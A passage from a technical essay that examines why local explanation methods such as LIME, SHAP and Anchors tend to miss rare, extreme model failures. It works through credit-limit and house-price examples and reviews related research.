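Anchors can miss failures in other ways too. For tables, *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) holds the features in the rule fixed and copies the rest of the values together from a single row of a validation dataset. This avoids many impossible combinations, but it also limits the copied values to combinations already in the dataset. For text, the method replaces words with others of the same part of speech and keeps the sentence length unchanged, so it cannot find a failure that occurs only in longer sentences. LIME for text only deletes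 words, so it cannot find a failure that an additional word would trigger.

### Narrow and wide neighbourhoods

Making the neighbourhood smaller can help find nearby failures if the sampler then draws closer to the explained input. Suppose it draws evenly from a box around that input in ten dimensions. If the box's width is halved in every dimension and the smaller box still contains the whole failure region, each draw is 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as likely to hit it. But if the failure region lies just outside the smaller box, the probability drops to zero. Choosing the better width therefore requires knowing where the failure is.

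LIME's kernel width changes the weights of the 5,000 sampled rows but not the rows themselves, so a narrower kernel cannot reveal a failure that the sample missed. *Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretablity* found a related problem on a random forest with a curved boundary between two classes. Even with a tuned kernel width, LIME did not reproduce the boundary's local direction well, because it still drew samples from the whole input space.

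A narrow kernel also leaves few samples to fit. With five binned columns, about one draw in 1,024 matches the explained row's bin in every column, or about five of the 5,000 draws. With ten columns, it is about one in a million. These rows are all encoded as the same string of ones, so a regression on them alone has no variation in the features to fit, and the ridge penalty sets the coefficients to zero. *s-LIME* (2022) reports this outcome in an experiment on wine data, where narrowing the kernel left surrogates with all-zero weights. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* adds that a coefficient can vanish at certain kernel widths, so a zero does not always mean that the model ignores the feature.

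*Green LIME* (2025) argues that LIME wastes computing time and energy because many of its samples get weights barely above zero. With the default bins, no weight is below about 0.41, so this criticism applies to narrower kernels or to LIME without binning.

In a small experiment, *OptiLIME* (2020) found that widening the kernel lowered the surrogate's R² but made repeated runs agree more closely. *LIME Pitfalls*, a set of lecture slides from SLDS LMU, gives the usual explanation that a wide kernel lets distant points influence the surrogate, while a narrow one leaves few points, and the surrogate may fit noise. A wide kernel can make an explanation more repeatable but less informative about a rare failure, because thousands of ordinary rows outweigh the failing row.

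There is no generally accepted way to choose the kernel width. *Conditional Local Importance by Quantile Expectations* (2024) found that narrower kernels recovered the structure of a simulated dataset more clearly, but notes that the structure of real data is unknown. According to *BayLIME* (2020), the best strategy is to try several settings and see whether the explanations make sense, though the paper admits that this invites bias. This rule is particularly bad for finding errors, because if one setting exposes strange behaviour in the model, its explanation will not make sense and the user will discard it.

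*On Locality of Local Explanation Models* (Ghalebikesabi, Ter-Minassian and colleagues, 2021) proposes Neighbourhood SHAP, a local version of SHAP. Its motivating example is a model with two features that returns 2x₂² if x₁ is positive and −x₂² otherwise. With x₂ fixed at 2, the output jumps from −4 to 8 as x₁ crosses zero. SHAP and LIME give x₁ the same attribution everywhere on one side of the jump, although one would expect x₁ to matter more close to it.

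Neighbourhood SHAP gives each set of background values the weight

exp( −D² / σ² )

where D is their distance from the explained input's values that they replace. Background values close to the originals therefore count more, and the attribution for x₁ shrinks as the jump gets further away. The method also relies less on unrealistic hybrids. In an illustration with data arranged in a ring, ordinary SHAP queried many points away from the ring, while the local version gave most weight to points on or near it.

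A very large neighbourhood width σ turns Neighbourhood SHAP back into ordinary SHAP, and as σ approaches zero, so do all the attributions. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues warn that a small σ makes the results more variable where data are sparse, and they recommend plotting the attributions over a range of widths. This takes little computation because changing σ only reweights outputs that the explainer already has, but for the same reason, no choice of σ can reveal a failure that the original queries missed. Methods that draw a new sample for each width need many more queries, but each new sample might include the failure.

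### What 95% precision leaves open

Anchors avoids the choice of a kernel width by returning a rule with explicit limits. The search usually has to establish a precision of 95% with 95% confidence. The model may return any other class in the remaining 5% of cases, or 50,000 of every million that meet the rule's conditions. If the explained class is correct throughout the region the rule covers, all of these disagreements are prediction errors. Precision measures how frequent they are, but not how severe they are or where in the region they occur.

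The formula for missed failures also shows that a small number of draws can be enough to accept a rule. If a rule's precision were only 95%, 59 draws would all agree with probability 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5%, so 59 agreeing draws can be enough to reject a precision of 95% or lower with 95% confidence. The actual search makes more draws because it compares many candidate rules and checks them repeatedly. But even 1,000 draws would have a 90% chance of missing a failure region that makes up one ten-thousandth of the rule's region.

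Anchors roughly achieves its intended average precision. Ribeiro and colleagues tested it on three datasets with three models each, and its average precision on unseen rows was between 93.4% and 99.7%. LIME's linear explanations had a precision between 65.7% and 81.0% when applied to unseen rows without regard to distance. Anchors is a large improvement for predicting what a model will usually do.

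*On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva, 2019) tests whether such rules also hold without exception. It translates boosted-tree models, with 50 trees per class, into logical constraints and gives them to a solver, a program that either proves a statement for every possible input or returns a counterexample. It tests LIME the same way, treating the explained input's values for its most important features as a rule. The table shows the share of explanations for which the solver found a counterexample.

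| Dataset | Anchors | LIME |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 80.5% | 61.3% |
| Lending | 3.0% | 24.0% |
| Recidivism | 99.4% | 94.1% |
| COMPAS (reoffending scores) | 84.4% | 71.9% |
| German credit | 99.7% | 85.3% |

These figures show that a sampled rule can rarely replace a proof, even on datasets with 9 to 21 features. They do not refute Anchors, whose claimed precision is only 95%, because a single counterexample among billions of possible inputs is enough to put a rule in this table. The solver requires the structure of the trees, so someone with only black-box access cannot use it.

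The model can be right about an input that is a counterexample to the rule. In one of the paper's examples, Anchors explains a small animal classifier's label "reptile" for a pit viper by the absence of hair, milk, teeth and fins. A toad in the same dataset meets all four conditions, but the model correctly calls it an amphibian. Ignatiev and colleagues use the solver to repair the rule. The new rule has six conditions, including a tail and no legs, and holds for every possible input.

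Other counterexamples could never occur. In the income data, for instance, the solver may return a husband who has never married. In *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True*, Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues (2022) therefore extract if-then rules that hold without exception in the training data, such as that every husband is married, and forbid the solver to violate them. They conclude that this can significantly improve the measured correctness of Anchors, LIME and SHAP. It is a fairer test of typical behaviour, but it may be too lenient for rare failures, because the rules can also exclude combinations that are possible but too rare to appear in the training data.

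### More draws and credible intervals

If the model is fast, one can make more draws. At the speed of the 1,000-tree forest in the original LIME experiments, 374,000 queries would take less than 4 minutes, and an explainer that also kept the largest gap would probably find the billion-euro failure. But each further condition with a probability of 0.02 multiplies the number of draws by 50. Finding a failure that depends on four features takes about 19 million draws, or 3 hours, and finding one that depends on five takes about 940 million, or more than 6 days. Nobody knows in advance how many conditions there are, and more draws do not help if p is zero.

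Slack and colleagues address the uncertainty itself. Their methods, BayesLIME and BayesSHAP, return a credible interval for each coefficient, meaning a range that contains the coefficient with, say, 95% probability under the method's assumptions. They assume that

f(z) = φ · z + ε

where φ is the list of coefficients and the error ε follows a bell curve. The variance of ε is larger for rows with a lower weight. This solves a real problem. In one of their examples, LIME gives contradictory explanations with 100 and with 2,000 draws, and the wide, overlapping intervals at 100 draws warn the user that the order of the features is still uncertain.

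The intervals describe how well the sample determines the best linear surrogate. Slack and colleagues prove that as the number of draws grows, the uncertainty about the coefficients shrinks to zero, while the uncertainty about the error term ε converges to the surrogate's remaining misfit. The intervals can therefore become extremely narrow even when the surrogate is badly wrong in a small region. Because ε measures misfit only over the whole sample, it looks small if every draw misses the failure. If its estimated standard deviation is 50, a gap of 1,000,000 between the model and the surrogate is 20,000 standard deviations from zero, which is practically impossible under a normal distribution. That low probability comes from assuming the distribution is normal, since no query reached the failure region.

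The calibration test for BayesLIME and BayesSHAP has the same limitation. It computed 95% intervals from 100 draws and checked how often they contained the coefficients from a fit with 10,000 draws. They did so 91.4% to 97.2% of the time for BayesLIME and 87.9% to 98.4% of the time for BayesSHAP. This is good evidence that the intervals predict what a larger sample would give. But 10,000 draws would still miss the three-feature failure 92% of the time, and then the two fits agree because both samples lack the rows where the failure occurs.

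BayesLIME can also estimate how many more draws an explanation needs. The user chooses the greatest acceptable width W for the interval, and the method makes a first sample of S draws. The number still to make, which they call perturbations-to-go, is

G = 4s² / ( π̄ · (W/1.96)² ) − S

for a 95% interval, where s² is the weighted average squared gap in the first sample and π̄ is the average weight. Suppose S = 200, s² = 2,500, π̄ = 0.5 and W = 10. Then G is about 570. If one of the first 200 draws hits the billion-euro failure, G jumps to about 770 million. Neither figure is close to the 374,000 draws needed to find the failure, because G answers a different question. In their experiment with handwritten digits, G ranged from 200 to 20,000, and even 20,000 draws would miss a failure with p = 8 in a million about 85% of the time.

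They also propose focused sampling, which queries the model where the surrogate's prediction is most uncertain. In a test on photographs of French bulldogs, this stabilised the explanation within a few hundred queries, whereas random sampling took over 1,000. For a candidate row z, the uncertainty is proportional to

( zᵀVz + 1 ) · s²

The matrix V depends on the rows drawn so far and their weights, but not on the model's outputs. The outputs enter only through s², which is the same for every candidate. Focused sampling therefore favours rows that are unusual compared with the earlier ones, regardless of how much the model and the surrogate differ near them. If an early draw hits the failure, the method does not specifically direct the next draws towards it, whereas an adaptive search for low fidelity would.

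## Explaining an input that is itself extreme

When a user wants the failing input itself explained, LIME does not need to find the failure by sampling, because it queries the model on that input first. The remaining question is how much of the failure the explanation shows.

Suppose a bank's model sets credit limits from yearly income and existing debt, all in euros:

f(income, debt) = 0.3 · income − 0.2 · debt

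Two applicants each earn 80,000 and owe 10,000. For the second, a clerk typed 80,000.00 without the decimal point, so the file shows an income of 8 million. The model predicts a limit of 22,000 for the first applicant and 2,398,000 for the second. If 22,000 is right for both, the second prediction is too high by almost 2.4 million.

### The top bin has no upper edge

If the quartiles of income in the training data are 25,000, 42,000 and 70,000, both applicants fall into LIME's top bin, which holds every income above 70,000, however large. Seldon's *Source code for alibi_detect.utils.discretizer*, from a different library, also cuts columns at percentiles, and it labels the top bin with only the feature's name, a "greater than" sign and the last cut-off.

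Like the houses of 95 and 120 m², two applicants in the same bins should get the same explanation, apart from sampling noise. The proof in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* does not cover inputs far outside the training range, such as an income of 8 million when the largest in the training data is 500,000. But this case is easy to work out by hand, because LIME draws its random samples in the same way for both applicants.

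Suppose the draws in the four income bins average 15,000, 33,000, 54,000 and 120,000, and those in the four debt bins average 2,000, 10,000, 20,000 and 50,000. Both debts are in the second bin. The coefficient for "income above 70,000" is 0.3 × (120,000 − 34,000) = +25,800, and the coefficient for the debt bin is −0.2 × (10,000 − 24,000) = +2,800. The intercept is 5,400.

| LIME, from the random draws alone | Income 80,000 | Income 8,000,000 |
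|---|---|---|
| Intercept | 5,400 | 5,400 |
| Income above 70,000 | +25,800 | +25,800 |
| Debt in the second bin | +2,800 | +2,800 |
| Surrogate's output | 34,000 | 34,000 |
| Model's output | 22,000 | 2,398,000 |
| Infidelity at the explained input | 12,000 | 2,364,000 |

The software's actual output would differ between the two applicants, because the first of the 5,000 rows is the applicant's own. For the second applicant, this row raises both coefficients by about 2,600. The income coefficient grows by a tenth, while the debt coefficient nearly doubles, although the debt has nothing to do with the mistake. The R² of the fit drops below 0.1.

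A careful user could notice that. LIME's documentation also lists a return value called `local_pred`, the surrogate's output for the explained input, which anyone can easily subtract from the model's output. A gap of more than 2 million is hard to overlook. But the gap measures how far the surrogate departs from the model, so it can't show whether the model's output is wrong. An applicant who really earns 8 million, and for whom 2,398,000 is the right limit, would produce exactly the same gap.

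Checking the surrogate on fresh samples would not replace this subtraction. In the experiments in *Probabilistic Linear Explanations*, the average error on new samples never differed by more than 0.005 from the average on the samples used for fitting. The surrogate can still be wrong about the one prediction the user asked about, because LIME does not force it to match f(x). The paper calls this constraint anchoring. LIME had a lower average error than the anchored surrogates, since it can choose from a strictly larger set of surrogates, but it lost this advantage when the paper measured the error against f(x) itself.

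Changing the bins does not solve the problem, because the top bin has no upper edge however many bins there are. LIME also offers deciles, which would separate the two applicants if the 90th percentile is 110,000. But the income of 8 million would then share a bin with an ordinary income of 120,000.

Switching off the binning can make the explanation worse. LIME then draws samples from a bell curve around the average of the training data and measures distance in standard deviations. If the average income is 55,500 and the standard deviation is 60,000, an income of 8 million is 132 standard deviations from the average. A typical sample then gets a weight of about e^(−7,800), which a computer stores as zero. Only the explained row has a nonzero weight, and a slope can't be estimated from a single row.

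The option to sample around the explained input fixes this. The draws then spread around 8 million, and LIME recovers the correct slope of 0.3. If the model were a random forest, every draw would lie beyond the forest's last split on income, so the output would not vary with income and the coefficient would be practically zero. A loan officer who knows that credit limits ought to depend on income might well find this strange and so discover that the model is extrapolating. The user has to change two default settings to get these results. LIME's maintainer lists better alternatives to binning, and better ways to sample around a point in a table, among the features he would like to add, according to a copy of the contributor notes on uithub.

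### What SHAP does with an extreme output

SHAP clearly distinguishes the two applicants. If the background sample has the same averages as LIME's draws (55,500 for income and 20,500 for debt), the average prediction is 12,550.

| SHAP | Income 80,000 | Income 8,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Average prediction | 12,550 | 12,550 |
| Income | +7,350 | +2,383,350 |
| Debt | +2,100 | +2,100 |
| Model's output | 22,000 | 2,398,000 |

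The two attributions for income differ by 2,376,000, exactly the difference between the two outputs. Because of the sum rule, the attributions only divide up the gap between f(x) and the average prediction, and the user can already see that gap from the prediction. With ten features, at least one attribution must be a tenth of the gap or more. Any extreme output therefore produces a large attribution, whether the output is right or wrong, and an alarm on large outputs would flag the same inputs with a single query.

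SHAP does identify the column behind the extreme output. This is trivial with two features, but if a model with 200 columns returns an absurd credit limit, an attribution of 2.4 million for income is a good place to start looking for the cause. This helps diagnose an error that somebody has already noticed.

The attributions reveal something that the output does not only when very large contributions cancel. Suppose an applicant has an income of 8 million and debts of 12 million. The model's output is 2,400,000 − 2,400,000 = 0, and many applicants get a limit of zero. SHAP gives +2,383,350 for income and −2,395,900 for debt. The sum rule allows this because it fixes only the total. If the model's slope for debt were off by 1%, this applicant's limit would be off by 24,000, which is more than the limit of the applicant who earns 80,000. Adding up the absolute values of the attributions would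 be an easy way to find such predictions. It would not show whether they are wrong, and a simple range check on the two inputs would also have caught this one.

With a random forest, SHAP has the same weakness as LIME's top bin. Incomes of 600,000 and 8 million are on the same side of every split, so the forest returns the same output for both whatever the other features are, and SHAP gives them identical attributions. In effect, the top bin starts at the last income split instead of the 75th percentile, which is an improvement, but it still has no upper limit.

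An extreme value can also distort the explanations of ordinary inputs if it gets into the background sample. Suppose one of the 100 background rows contains the clerk's 8 million in place of an average income. The sample's average income rises from 55,500 to about 135,000. The applicant who earns 80,000, which is more than three quarters of the customers earn, now gets an attribution of about −16,500 for income.

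### Queries on combinations that do not exist

SHAP computes these attributions by querying the model on hybrids, which are particularly strange when the input is extreme. With ten features, 511 of the 1,024 sets keep the income of 8 million and take at least one other value from a background row. With 100 background rows, that makes 51,100 queries that combine this income with values from, for example, a student, a pensioner or a part-time cleaner. If incomes in the training data stop at 500,000, the model was not trained on anything like these hybrids.

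All 512 differences that SHAP averages into the attribution for income involve an income of 8 million, so they all depend on how the model extrapolates. This is harmless for the linear credit model because the slope is 0.3 everywhere. With a neural network, nobody knows the outputs at such an income until they query the model, and training did not constrain those outputs to be sensible.

*Explaining any black box model using real data* (Björklund, Henelius and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the difficulty with points that lie in two narrow bands, where a feature x₂ is close to −1 or +1. Two classifiers can fit these points equally well but behave differently in the empty space between the bands. An explainer that samples evenly around a point also samples the empty space, and may assign x₂ high importance there. That is accurate for the model, but Björklund and colleagues doubt that it is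 relevant to a user who will never encounter a point in that space. They conclude that explanations may be arbitrary when the samples do not resemble the training data.

This objection is fair for everyday predictions but weaker when the purpose is to find rare failures. The next unusual applicant may come from that empty space, so it is useful to know what the model does there. But SHAP averages the strange queries with the ordinary ones and returns a single number per feature, so the user cannot tell whether a large attribution comes from the applicant's real situation or from an unrealistic query, such as a cleaner with an income of 8 million.

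Björklund and colleagues propose SLISE, a method that creates no new inputs. It takes existing rows of data and the model's outputs for them, and looks for a linear function that passes exactly through the explained input and comes within a tolerance ε of the model on as many other rows as possible. Leaving aside the terms that keep the coefficients small, it minimises a sum over the n rows, in which r is the gap between the linear function and the model's output:

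- a row with |r| ≤ ε contributes r²/n − ε²
- a row with |r| > ε contributes 0

Since r²/n is small, each row within the tolerance lowers the sum by nearly ε². All other rows count equally, so a row on which the model's output is a billion too high has no more effect than one just outside the tolerance. This makes the method robust and suits it to describing typical behaviour, but the rows it discards are the ones that matter for detecting enormous errors. In their experiments, Björklund and colleagues chose ε so that the matching rows came as close as possible to half of the data, which leaves about half unexplained.

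Requiring the line to pass through the explained input rules out a gap like LIME's 2,364,000, but it creates a new problem when that input is extreme. Suppose the model is a random forest whose output is 148,000 for every income above 500,000, and the explained income is 8 million. Most rows have incomes near 50,000 and outputs near 13,000. The line has to run from the extreme point back to the ordinary ones, so its slope is about 135,000 / 7,950,000 = 0.017. This slope is wrong at both ends of the line, because the forest's output rises by roughly 0.3 per euro of income among ordinary applicants and does not change around 8 million. The value of 0.017 is the average change across a range that contains no data.

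### Counterfactuals without data behind them

A counterfactual explanation is a changed version of the input that the model puts in a different class. A rejected applicant might learn that the model would have accepted the application with an income of 52,000. An explainer finds such a point by searching the space around the applicant, and it may return one where no data supports the model's answer.

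Laugel, Lesot and colleagues (2019), in *The Dangers of Post-hoc Interpretability*, tested how often this can happen. They call a counterfactual justified if a continuous path connects it to a training row that the model classifies correctly, and the model returns the same class all along the path. They can't check every point on a path through a black box, so they use a chain of closely spaced sample points. Without such a chain, the counterfactual lies in an isolated pocket.

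They drew a ball around each test input that reached as far as the nearest correctly classified training row of another class. They filled the ball with random points, queried the model on them and checked which of the points with the new class they could link to the training data, widening the search where necessary. They used random forests with 200 trees and, for one dataset, also a support vector classifier, which draws a smooth boundary between the classes. They then ran three counterfactual methods on the most vulnerable inputs, where at least a quarter of the sampled counterfactuals were unjustified.

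| Dataset and model | Inputs with an unjustified counterfactual nearby | Counterfactuals that were justified at vulnerable inputs, by method |
|---|---|---|
| Iris flowers, forest | 41% | 63% to 70% |
| Half-moons (artificial), forest | 37% | 67% to 83% |
| Boston housing, forest | 63% | 84% to 100% |
| Boston housing, support vector classifier | 29% | 93% to 100% |
| Recidivism, forest | 81% | 94% to 98% |

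The last column is much less alarming than the middle one, and it shows that an explainer will not necessarily end up in a nearby pocket. On the recidivism data, four in five inputs had a pocket nearby, but at most 6% of the counterfactuals that the methods returned were in one, even among the most vulnerable inputs.

Laugel and colleagues suppose that inputs far from the model's decision boundary are more at risk, because the ball around them is larger. Many extreme inputs would be far from the boundary. The published results do not confirm the hypothesis, because they are averages over all test inputs.

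Laugel and colleagues treat the pockets as a nuisance for explanations, and note that a model has to generalise beyond its data anyway. But pockets might help find errors. If a model accepts loan applications in a small region that contains no correctly classified customer, somebody should check that region, though the model may be right about it. The absence of pockets also proves little. Logistic regression never produces unjustified counterfactuals, because each of its two classes fills a single connected half of the space, but it can still be badly wrong about extreme inputs. Identifying a pocket also requires the training rows and their true labels, which an explainer with only black-box access does not have. Laugel and colleagues warn that sampling too few points will miss small pockets, so a search for pockets can also miss rare failures.

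### Measurements of fidelity in the tails

In Eshbaugh's experiment on Californian house prices, the network trained on the middle 80% of incomes had to predict prices in the lowest tenth of incomes as well as the highest. The surrogate's RMSE in the table is the network's RMSE plus the difference that Eshbaugh reports.

| Income group | Network's RMSE | Surrogate's RMSE | Fidelity (R² of surrogate against network) |
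|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest tenth | 0.548 | 0.676 | 0.289 |
| Middle 80% | 0.519 | 0.718 | about 0.65 |
| Highest tenth | 0.927 | 0.841 | about 0.65 |

In the lowest tenth, fidelity fell by more than half while the network's error rose by only 6%, the reverse of the pattern in the highest tenth. A bank that used low fidelity as a warning sign would have investigated the lowest tenth and trusted the network in the highest tenth, where it was least accurate.

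Eshbaugh attributes the drop in the lowest tenth to the network being highly nonlinear there. A simpler explanation may be that predicted prices vary little among poor districts, so the same absolute gap between surrogate and network gives a lower R². The surrogate's predictions were closer to the true prices in the lowest tenth than in the middle group, but it is hard to say which explanation is right without knowing the absolute gaps.

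This evidence about local explanations is indirect, because the surrogate is a single linear model for the whole dataset, whereas LIME fits a new surrogate for each input and could do better or worse in either tail. Eshbaugh argues that the result has wider relevance because people often use surrogates, or collections of local explanations, to reason about a model as a whole. In another of his tests, on medical insurance costs, a linear surrogate reached a fidelity of 0.92 to a network but missed the part of the network's behaviour that made the network better than a linear model. Against the true costs, the surrogate had an R² of 0.67, compared with 0.87 for the network and 0.78 for an ordinary linear regression on the data.

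Research on fairness comes closer to a direct test, because a group with few training rows in some range is in a similar position to an extreme input. *Understanding Disparities in Post Hoc Machine Learning Explanation* (Mhasawade, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) summarises earlier studies that found that the fidelity of LIME, SHAP and several gradient methods differed by race and gender on data about credit, income, college admissions, medicine and reoffending. More robust training of the surrogates reduced the differences for neural networks on three datasets but not on a fourth, and nobody had worked out why.

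Mhasawade and colleagues therefore created the conditions themselves. They simulated 20,000 people in two groups and removed from the training data all members of one group whose value of a feature L was below a threshold. The rest covered between 20% and 100% of the range of L in the test data. They ran LIME without binning the features, with 1,000 samples per explanation, and measured fidelity as the share of people for whom the surrogate and the model gave the same class. They did something similar with a real dataset on whether people earn more than $50,000, removing men who worked more than a certain number of hours per week. The table shows the difference in fidelity between the groups, in percentage points.

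| Model | Simulation, 20% of range | Simulation, full range | Income data, 20% of range | Income data, full range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network, group known | 4.46 | 0.18 | 0.50 | 2.93 |
| Neural network, group not known | 0.84 | 0.18 | 4.61 | 2.94 |
| Logistic regression, group known | 2.2 | 0.08 | 0.46 | 0.53 |
| Logistic regression, group not known | 0.05 | 0.08 | 2.14 | 0.41 |

In the simulation, the missing range mattered mainly when the model was given each person's group, plausibly because it could then treat the group's members separately and had to extrapolate. Without that information, a model can learn from the other group's rows in the same range. The income data showed the reverse pattern, with larger gaps from missing data when the model was not given a person's gender, so the simulated result may not carry over to real data.

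Having few rows alone did much less harm. When Mhasawade and colleagues shrank one group to 5% of the simulated training data without cutting off any range, the differences were at most 1.6 points. The largest difference in the simulations, 27.63 points, occurred when L affected the outcome differently in the two groups and the neural network had no information about group membership. That difference was unrelated to missing data.

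These figures are averages over whole groups, including people within the range the training data covered. They also compare only classes, so a slightly wrong surrogate counts the same as an absurdly wrong one. A fidelity gap of 4.46 points could reflect a complete breakdown in the missing range or a mild deterioration everywhere.

The obvious experiment is to sort test inputs by how many training rows lie near them and compare the fidelity of LIME or SHAP in sparse and dense regions. No such test seems to have appeared in 2025 or 2026. The closest recent work addresses related problems. *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025), a review of LIME's many variants, lists overly simple surrogates and the failure to generate meaningful altered inputs among the causes of low fidelity. Shrestha and colleagues break down LIME's errors by dataset and classifier but not by data density, although they would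 only need to add each input's distance from the training rows to the errors they already have.

*ITL-LIME* (2025) addresses scarce data by replacing LIME's artificial samples with real rows near the explained input, taken partly from the small dataset itself and partly from a larger one on a related subject. In its experiments, this significantly improved both fidelity and stability. A bank with few very rich customers could in principle borrow rows from a private bank that has many. But the method is meant for datasets that are small overall, not for large ones with few extreme rows.

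Attributions can also help to detect unusual data when an analyst compares many of them. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) compares the distribution of attributions on new data with the distribution on old data, and treats a difference as a sign that the population has changed. In one test, the new data included an ethnic category that the old data lacked. SHAP and LIME detected such changes about equally well, but LIME was much slower, and its dependence on the choice of neighbourhood can cause false alarms and missed changes. The method needs no true values, which makes it attractive for monitoring. However, it compares whole populations, so one applicant with a missing decimal point hardly changes a distribution of thousands of attributions.

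## What an explanation at one input implies about other inputs

A bank explains only some of its model's predictions, and the input on which the model fails may not be among them. An explanation of an ordinary input would still help if it limited what the model can output elsewhere. To find out whether it does, Günther and colleagues set aside all sampling problems and assume that the explainer computes every gradient, average and precision exactly. They conjecture informally that a model with useful local explanations at every input has to be simple already.

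They define usefulness by what a recipient learns. The recipient knows in advance that the model f belongs to some class F, for example all decision trees with at most three levels of splits. The recipient then sees the output f(x₀), and after that the explanation at x₀. Each step leaves a smaller set of candidates:

F_predict = functions in F with the same output as f at x₀

F_explain = functions in F_predict that also have the same explanation at x₀

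Ruling out a few functions is not enough. The gradient of a decision tree is zero almost everywhere, so learning that it is zero at x₀ excludes only trees with a split exactly at x₀. Günther and colleagues therefore call an explanation informative only if it lowers the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class of functions can fit random labels:

Rₙ(F) = average of [ max over g in F of (1/n) Σ σᵢ · g(xᵢ) ]

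Here x₁ to xₙ are random inputs, and each σᵢ is +1 or −1 depending on a coin flip. If outputs lie between −1 and 1, a class that can reproduce every sequence of coin flips has a complexity of 1, and a class with a single function has a complexity of 0. An explanation is informative if

Rₙ(F_explain) < Rₙ(F_predict)

If the model f is known to be linear, its output and gradient at one input determine it completely, so F_explain contains only f.

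### Patching a function around the explained input

For the class of all differentiable functions with outputs between −1 and 1, the gradient is not informative. The proof takes any function g that agrees with f at x₀ and changes it without affecting how well it fits the coin flips:

1. Draw the n random inputs. With probability 1, none of them is exactly x₀, so some small ball around x₀ contains none of them.
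2. Inside a ball of half that radius, replace g with f.
3. Outside the larger ball, leave g as it was, and join the two parts smoothly in between.

The patched function has the same output and gradient as f at x₀, so it belongs to F_explain. It also matches g at all n random inputs, so F_explain can fit anything F_predict can, and the two complexities are equal. The same argument works for functions that stay within a tiny distance ε of a straight line, because the gradient may reflect only a small wiggle.

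SHAP averages the model's outputs over the whole dataset, but its attributions at x₀ depend only on that average and on the outputs for inputs that share at least one feature value with x₀. If the features are continuous, random inputs share none. A tree of unlimited depth can therefore put a tiny leaf with any label around each random input and keep the attributions at x₀ the same by changing its outputs slightly somewhere else to restore the average. An anchor with 95% precision leaves 5% of the rule's region where the model may disagree with the rule, and the tiny leaves can fit there.

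The table lists the main results. A limit on curvature means that the gradient cannot change faster than a fixed rate.

| Explanation | Not informative if f could be | Informative if f is known to be |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | any differentiable function with bounded outputs | a function with limited slope and curvature |
| SHAP | a decision tree of any depth | a tree of limited depth |
| Anchor with precision below 100% | a decision tree of any depth | a tree of limited depth |
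| Anchor with 100% precision | | a decision tree of any depth |
| Some input with a different label | a tree of any depth, or any continuous function | a tree of limited depth |
| The nearest input with a different label | | a tree of any depth, or any continuous function |
| Gradient, with a guarantee on how fast it changes within a given radius | | a differentiable function with limited slope |

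A limit on slope alone does not make the gradient informative, because the slope could still change to another permitted value within a tiny distance. The explanations that work for large classes all describe a whole region. For example, if an explanation gives the nearest input with a different label, every closer input must have the same label as x₀. But Günther and colleagues point out that practical counterfactual methods search heuristically and do not guarantee finding the nearest one.

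Perfect rules can also be hard to obtain. *On the Limits of Sufficient Explanations* (2026) studies the corresponding problem for structured data such as graphs, where an explanation is sufficient if every extension of it keeps the same label. A sufficient explainer exists only if there are no co-bounds, the paper's term for inputs that are counterexamples to sufficiency. In a dataset of enzymes, only 2.2% of the instances are co-bounds, but eliminating co-bounds would require relabelling 82%. For a table, fixing every feature at its exact value always gives a perfect rule, but with continuous features such a rule covers practically nothing.

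The assumption of exact computation favours the explainers. *The Query Channel* (2026) argues that even where a simple and valid explanation exists, the random masking in LIME and Kernel SHAP may fail to recover it. It also summarises a result by Rao, close to the conjecture, that an explanatory model whose shortest description is much shorter than the original model's must have a non-negligible approximation error.

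### A spike elsewhere in the model

Suppose a model has a rare failure. It is identical to the house-price model from the earlier examples, f(area, age) = 40 + 3 · area − 0.5 · age, except that it adds a million euros to houses of 150 to 151 m² that are 40 to 41 years old, and one house in 10,000 falls in this range. At the example house of 120 m² and 10 years, both models output 395 and have the gradient (3, −0.5).

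The spike raises the average prediction by 0.1, or 100 euros, so SHAP's two attributions each fall by 50 euros. Even this change can disappear. Suppose half of all houses are both smaller than 120 m² and older than 10 years, and the second model also values these houses 200 euros lower. The average then returns to its old value, and SHAP again gives exactly +75 for area and +12.5 for age.

Even a perfect anchor does not reveal the spike. The rule "area over 90 m² and age up to 50 years" guaranteed the label "expensive", and it covers the houses in the spike, which keep that label after the model adds a million euros to their predicted prices. The anchor is informative in Günther and colleagues' sense because it fixes the label throughout a region, but it puts no upper limit on the predicted price.

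A known curvature limit is much more powerful. If the gradient changes by at most β per unit of distance, a standard inequality that Günther and colleagues use in their proofs gives

| f(z) − tangent at x₀, evaluated at z | ≤ (β/2) · r²

for any input z at distance r from x₀. Suppose β = 0.01 with area in square metres and age in years. A house of 150 m² and 40 years is about 42 units from the example house, so the model's output there can differ from the tangent by at most 9, or 9,000 euros. This excludes the spike. At a distance of 1,000 units, the same limit allows a gap of 5 million euros.

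The explanation provides the tangent, but the inequality relies mostly on the curvature limit, which must come from another source. Decision trees have jumps, and the slope of a ReLU network changes abruptly where a unit switches on or off, so in general no finite β exists for either. If a developer guarantees a limit only within some radius of x₀, the inequality holds only there. Establishing such a guarantee for a black box may take a very large number of queries.

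A limit on tree depth helps less with this spike. Isolating it takes two splits on area and two on age, so a tree with four levels can contain it. SHAP is informative for trees of that depth, but only in the sense that the complexity falls by some amount, however small. Günther and colleagues leave measuring the amount of information for future work.

Explaining more inputs does not necessarily help either. They note that their negative results extend to any number of explanations. For gradients, this is because one can patch the function around each explained input in the same way.

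### Functions without a maximum

Most of these results assume that the model's outputs are bounded, often between −1 and 1, which keeps the Rademacher complexity finite. For a class of unbounded functions, the complexity can be infinite both before and after the explanation. In that case the explanation is uninformative under the definition, even if it has excluded many functions.

The patching argument does not depend on the bound. If the model could be any differentiable function, with no bound on its outputs, its value at an unexplained input could be any number, whatever its gradient at x₀, so the explanation does not limit the size of an error there.

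Suppose instead that slopes are unlimited but the curvature is at most β. Before the recipient learns the gradient, the model could be arbitrarily steep, so the complexity is infinite. Afterwards, the model's output at distance r from the explained input must be within (β/2) · r² of a known tangent, so the complexity is finite over any bounded set of inputs. But if the inputs are unbounded, the possible gap between the model and the tangent is unbounded too.

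### Attributions compared with guessing

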